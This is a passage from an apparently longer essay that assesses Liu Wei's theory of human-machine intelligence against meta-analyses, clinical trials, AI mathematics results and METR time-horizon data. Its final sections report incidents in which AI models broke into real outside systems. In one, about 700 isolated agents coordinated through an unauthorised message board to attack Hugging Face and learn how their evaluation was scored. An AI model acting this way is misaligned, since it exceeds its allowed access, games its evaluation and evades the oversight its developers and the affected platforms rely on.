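Even a perfectly documented case of a wolf child would support only a claim about upbringing. The claim that an adult's intelligence is located in a larger system goes further, and philosophers have debated it in connection with the extended mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook and writes down what he needs to remember. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people.

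Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being closely connected to a thinking process does not make something part of it. A mathematician uses a pencil to do a sum, but the pencil does not think that two and two make four. Clark replies that nobody said it did, and that a single neuron does not think either but can still be part of something that does. He judges the pencil or notebook by the job it does in the whole process, and by whether people would call that job cognitive if a brain did it.

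Clark's reply would help Liu with people and machines that are working together now, such as a pilot using speed markers, which resemble Otto's notebook. It does not help with the wolf children, because an upbringing is a past cause and has no present function. It also falls short of Liu's constitutive claim that intelligence belongs only to the whole, since Otto remains intelligent when he puts his notebook down. And if a part counts because of the job it does, whatever it is made of, a machine might do the job that Liu reserves for a person, so someone can accept the extended mind and still expect AGI built from machines alone.

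### Other Chinese views of AGI

Duan Weiwen (2024) takes the opposite view in a paper published in the same journal issue as Liu's, *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建* ("The Road to AGI and Rebuilding the Plasticity of Human Intelligence"). He argues that large language models have opened the road to AGI. He says that these models reflect the structure of the world, and that interaction between people and machines has made AI a synthetic intelligence based on human data. Like Liu, Duan starts from interaction, but he sees it as a reason to think AGI is getting closer.

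The linguist Yuan Yulin (2025), in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* ("What Did ChatGPT and Other Language Models Get Right?"), explains how this might work. He analyses sentences containing the noun "table" or the adjective "hungry". People write about putting things on tables and about what they do when hungry, so a model trained on enough text can learn how people deal with objects and sensations. Yuan compares the model to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows but can work out something about what casts them. If he is right, a model trained only on text can learn a lot about open settings, though this does not show that it can act well in them.

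Wang and Ma argue that all of AI's supposed bottlenecks can in principle be overcome. They answer the objection that programs handle symbols without understanding them by describing a robot that connects spoken instructions to the things around it and to its own plans. They say such a robot should count as understanding. This is close to Liu's requirement that a system interact with its surroundings, but the robot meets it without a human partner.

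They still think AGI is impossible but superintelligence is possible. They argue that nobody can draw a definite line between human-level AI and human intelligence, whereas superintelligence would be easy to recognise. This argument is weak because most developers would call a machine a success if people could not tell its intelligence from a human's.

Other papers in the journal issue discuss how to define AGI. Liu Yongmou (2024), in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The Complex Faces of AGI"), says that technical writers have no agreed definition or measure of AGI, so Liu Wei's three requirements are one proposal among several. Yan Hongxiu (2024), in *论通用人工智能之"通"* ("On the 'General' in AGI"), says a general system should have practical intelligence, such as common sense, and warns against technology that dehumanises people.

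Many leading Chinese scientists share Liu's doubts about language models, and Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quote about a dozen. Zhu compares China's progress on these models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Tang Jie, who founded the AI company Zhipu, thinks human-level AI has to be embodied in the world. Hannas and colleagues do not quote Liu or name him as an author on any of the 24 papers they single out.

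Liu should be kept apart from this group because most of its members want a better machine, with a body, a more brain-like design or built-in values. A later report, *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), describes embodied AI as intelligence that develops through interaction between body, brain and environment. Liu's theory also requires an environment, but a robot can interact with one when no person is present. Liu's university is among eight that plan to offer a degree in embodied AI.

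Some sceptics are closer to Liu Wei. In *The Grail Quest* (2024), Xue and Liu give up on a universal embodied AGI and propose systems that model their local world and act on their own within it. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?* (2026) recommends "bounded intelligence" and AI that people can trust and use. Each paper gives a practical reason to build something other than AGI, and neither proposal depends on the claim that machines can never be intelligent on their own.

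### Ethics and governance

In the 2022 article, Liu wrote that ethics is a complex pattern of behaviour for people and even harder for machines to understand, so the "ethical design" of AI may be "more like science fiction than science". He therefore leaves value judgements to people.

Other Chinese researchers want to put values into the machine, though this leaves open whose values to use. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), co-written by the computer scientist Huang Tiejun, recommends strict limits on an AGI's basic value orientation and calls for developers to give it human values. Zhu's Tong Test examines values as well as abilities, because he thinks people will trust AI only if they recognise its values as their own. Hannas and colleagues add that an AI driven by socialist values would suit the Communist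 Party, which worries that large models could undermine its control.

Some evidence supports Liu's doubt. Hannas and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a language model made widely different ethical decisions when researchers gave it the same dilemma in different languages. That is a serious fault in a system meant to have stable values, but better training might reduce it.

"Ethical design" can also mean ordinary safeguards. A speed limiter keeps a lorry below 90 kilometres an hour without understanding why speeding is dangerous, and engineers can stop a hospital system from releasing records without a doctor's approval. Liu's objection applies to machines that are supposed to understand ethics, not to safeguards like these.

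Another argument for leaving value judgements to people doesn't depend on suanji. Even if a machine judged well, patients or citizens might want a person to answer for the decision. Wang and Ma ask who is responsible when a doctor follows an AI system's wrong diagnosis, and when the doctor overrules the system and is wrong. Under Liu's scheme, the doctor would seem to be responsible in both cases because she makes the final judgement, though Liu does not draw this conclusion himself.

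That answer is fair only if she had the time and information to disagree. A doctor who has a minute to check each scan may end up approving whatever the system proposes. The problem is worse in the military settings Liu often uses as examples. He praises China for submitting a position paper on AI ethics to a 2022 meeting on conventional weapons, but an officer facing an incoming missile may have only seconds to make the value judgement his scheme assigns to her.

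## What experiments and AI systems in use show

Most of the researchers whose results bear on Liu's theory studied whether AI helps people do a job or how much a model can do without help. None set out to test the theory, and few varied the environment. Their results are therefore most useful for judging the performance reading (that people and machines do better together than either does alone) and Liu's claim that machines lack suanji.

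### People working with older AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, as a test of the performance reading requires.

They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of about two points. The performance reading was therefore false of these systems on average.

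A lot depended on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was equally accurate on two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
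| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These findings suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, Liu's advice to combine people and machines will apply to fewer tasks as machines improve, because people will outperform machines less often.

The effect of combining humans and AI also differed between kinds of task, and the difference was statistically significant. Performance fell when people had to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and rose a little when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

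Liu could fairly reply that these experiments tested little of what he proposes. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision. His design scheme combines people and machines at input, during processing and at output, so the experiments mostly tested only one of its three stages. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on. Most of the tasks also had a known right answer, which left little room for the value judgements that Liu wants people to make.

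The comparison is also rather strict, because an experimenter learns which partner is better only after testing both. A hospital that doesn't know whether its doctors or its software read scans more accurately might still be wise to use both.

### Generative AI and recent trials

Most of those experiments used AI that classified or predicted things. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The new analysis covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the result is not good evidence that human–AI teams are getting worse.

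Combinations of people and AI did better where each handled different parts of the work, which partly supports Liu's scheme. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory, since the experiments with a division of labour may also have differed in other ways. Only 171 of their 1,955 results included a measurement of AI alone, so most experimenters had shown that AI helps people but had not tested whether adding a person improves on the AI's own performance.

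In a 2025 trial in *Nature Medicine*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors five cases based on real patients and asked how they would manage them. Doctors who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only the usual reference tools. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, scoring 0.9 points lower, with a confidence interval from 9 points lower to 7 points higher. Doctors might be expected to add something to the model's performance on this task, because managing a patient involves weighing risks and benefits, and the interval is wide enough that they may have made a modest contribution.

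Andrew Bean and colleagues reported a much worse result from combining people with AI in the same journal in 2026. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who looked for information in their usual way. Users often left out symptoms or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the model's answer. Liu is right that interaction can change what a system achieves, but here people and models together did much worse than the models alone.

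METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a programming trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. By February 2026, METR had newer data suggesting that AI was speeding developers up (METR, 2026). Neither dataset includes AI working alone, so neither can settle the performance reading. But Liu's scheme has people decide when to rely on the machine, and a person who misjudges how much it is helping is likely to decide badly.

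### Mathematics with less and less human help

Outside the laboratory, the clearest record of what AI can do with little help comes from mathematics, where researchers can write a proof in a language such as Lean and have a program check every step.

People contributed most to the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the plan Anthropic gave its AI agents closely followed his proof. In August 2026 dozens of these agents, running Anthropic's Claude, rewrote the argument in Lean under one researcher's direction. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they took about eleven days and left no step unproved.

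The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform built by academics. It kept each statement in a shared tree, separate from its proof, with a plain-language description so that other agents could find and reuse it. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory where two of the builders work, says that Prove2Me made the proof possible. The agents had to prove 29,500 intermediate theorems, so a good way of sharing them must have helped. But without a comparison run on a simpler platform, nobody can tell how much the agents' environment contributed to their success.

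Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem fits Liu's account well, since people supplied the theorem, the route and the workspace. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about AI's capacity for discovery. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise a proof of the theorem, told The Next Web (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*) that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

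The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns functions closely tied to the prime numbers. There was no earlier proof to follow. The Lean version of the proof is 17.4 million lines long.

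That month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song also presented a new algorithm in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). It finds a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had a method that achieved this with random choices, and another that came very close without them, but fully achieving it without random choices had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' statement that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

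It can be hard to establish how much people contributed. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the idea came partly from people who were not working with the agents.

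In October OpenAI released 372 results at once. They included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs.

### Whether discovery needs suanji

These results create a dilemma for Liu, who credits the discoveries of Newton and Einstein partly to suanji. If new ideas in mathematics require suanji, the model behind the spanning-tree algorithm has some suanji. If they don't, suanji is unnecessary for at least this kind of discovery, and Liu has to base his argument on value judgement.

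The spanning-tree paper is especially awkward for Liu's theory because the machine produced the ideas and people checked the steps, reversing the usual roles. This goes well beyond the looser division of labour that Liu expected.

One could defend Liu by saying that people chose the problems, but this supports only a claim about choosing problems and gives up the one about solving them. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers in 2009, and AI proved it in November 2026, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. Someone had to make the value judgement that the question was worth asking. But a doctoral student often gets her problem from a supervisor, and mathematicians still credit her with the solution.

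The models also learned from human work. Like the case of the wolf children, this shows where an ability came from, but it doesn't show whether a trained model still needs a human partner.

A better reply is that mathematicians want to understand why something is true. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the unique games conjecture, found OpenAI's proof full of unclear passages and unexplained references to earlier work. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, also faults current AI proofs for lacking understanding, and expects teams of people and AI to map thousands of problems at once. On this view, Khanna and his colleagues did an essential part of the work when they made their proof readable. Still, a correct proof settles whether a statement is true even if nobody can follow it, and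 later models may write clearer proofs.

If Liu applies the first two replies to every case, the theory cannot be tested. People build all AI systems and wrote much of what those systems learn from, so anything a machine did would count as the work of people and machines together. The theory would also do little to help a developer predict what a machine will fail at without human help.

To avoid this, Liu would have to say beforehand which human contributions matter. Suppose he says that only people can choose worthwhile problems. Researchers could mix problems chosen by models with problems chosen by mathematicians, then ask other mathematicians to rate them without knowing where each came from. If the models' problems were rated as highly, that claim would be false.

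### Long tasks and matters of judgement

METR has tried something a little like this. Much of its work concerns time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success:

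P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and a and b are numbers fitted to each model. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the chance of success is one half, which occurs when a = b log t. A model with a horizon of two hours would complete about half the tasks that take an expert two hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. The best public models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Tasks this long involve many decisions that nobody listed in advance, so it is hard to maintain that machines can only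 compute in closed settings.

The exact time horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

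METR's tests of judgement give Liu's theory more support. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is close to what Liu means by suanji.

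Scarce feedback could also explain the gap. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is much easier when a computer can recognise success. A program can run a piece of code thousands of times in an afternoon, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good. If scarce feedback is the cause, the gap could close as developers find better ways to score such work. Kinniment and colleagues already see some progress on tasks that are hard to score. Liu's explanation would look stronger if models stayed weak at judgement even after long training with good feedback.

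### Surroundings and aims nobody set

Liu also predicts that what a machine can do depends on where it works. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people) with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Real work is messier than a test, so this is roughly what Liu would expect. But the tasks differ as well as the settings, and a fair test would use the same tasks in both.

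An AI system that misjudges its environment can be dangerous. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models saw signs that the systems were real but discounted them. In Liu's terms, this was a failure of situation awareness, and its causes included the instructions and the network as well as the model.

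Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026), two prominent critics of the AI industry, blame poor security for the year's hacking incidents. They argue that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. Liu's theory supports looking beyond the machine, but it doesn't rule out the model's behavior as a cause, because a more careful model given the same false briefing might have stopped when the evidence changed.

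Another incident, described in a METR investigation published in August 2026, bears on Liu's requirement that an AGI find tasks for itself. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

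Nobody had given the agents that task, so they come closer to meeting Liu's requirement than an agent that writes exercises on request. It is much less clear whether they also acted from values of their own. A student who breaks into the examiner's office may have thought of the idea herself but be doing it only for the grade. The agents' focus on the scoring could likewise have come from training that rewarded high scores.

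The incident is also a good example of emergence, since the agents coordinated in a way no single agent could have. But Liu's "system wisdom" includes people, and here people had only built the agents and the network. The agents organised the attack among themselves.
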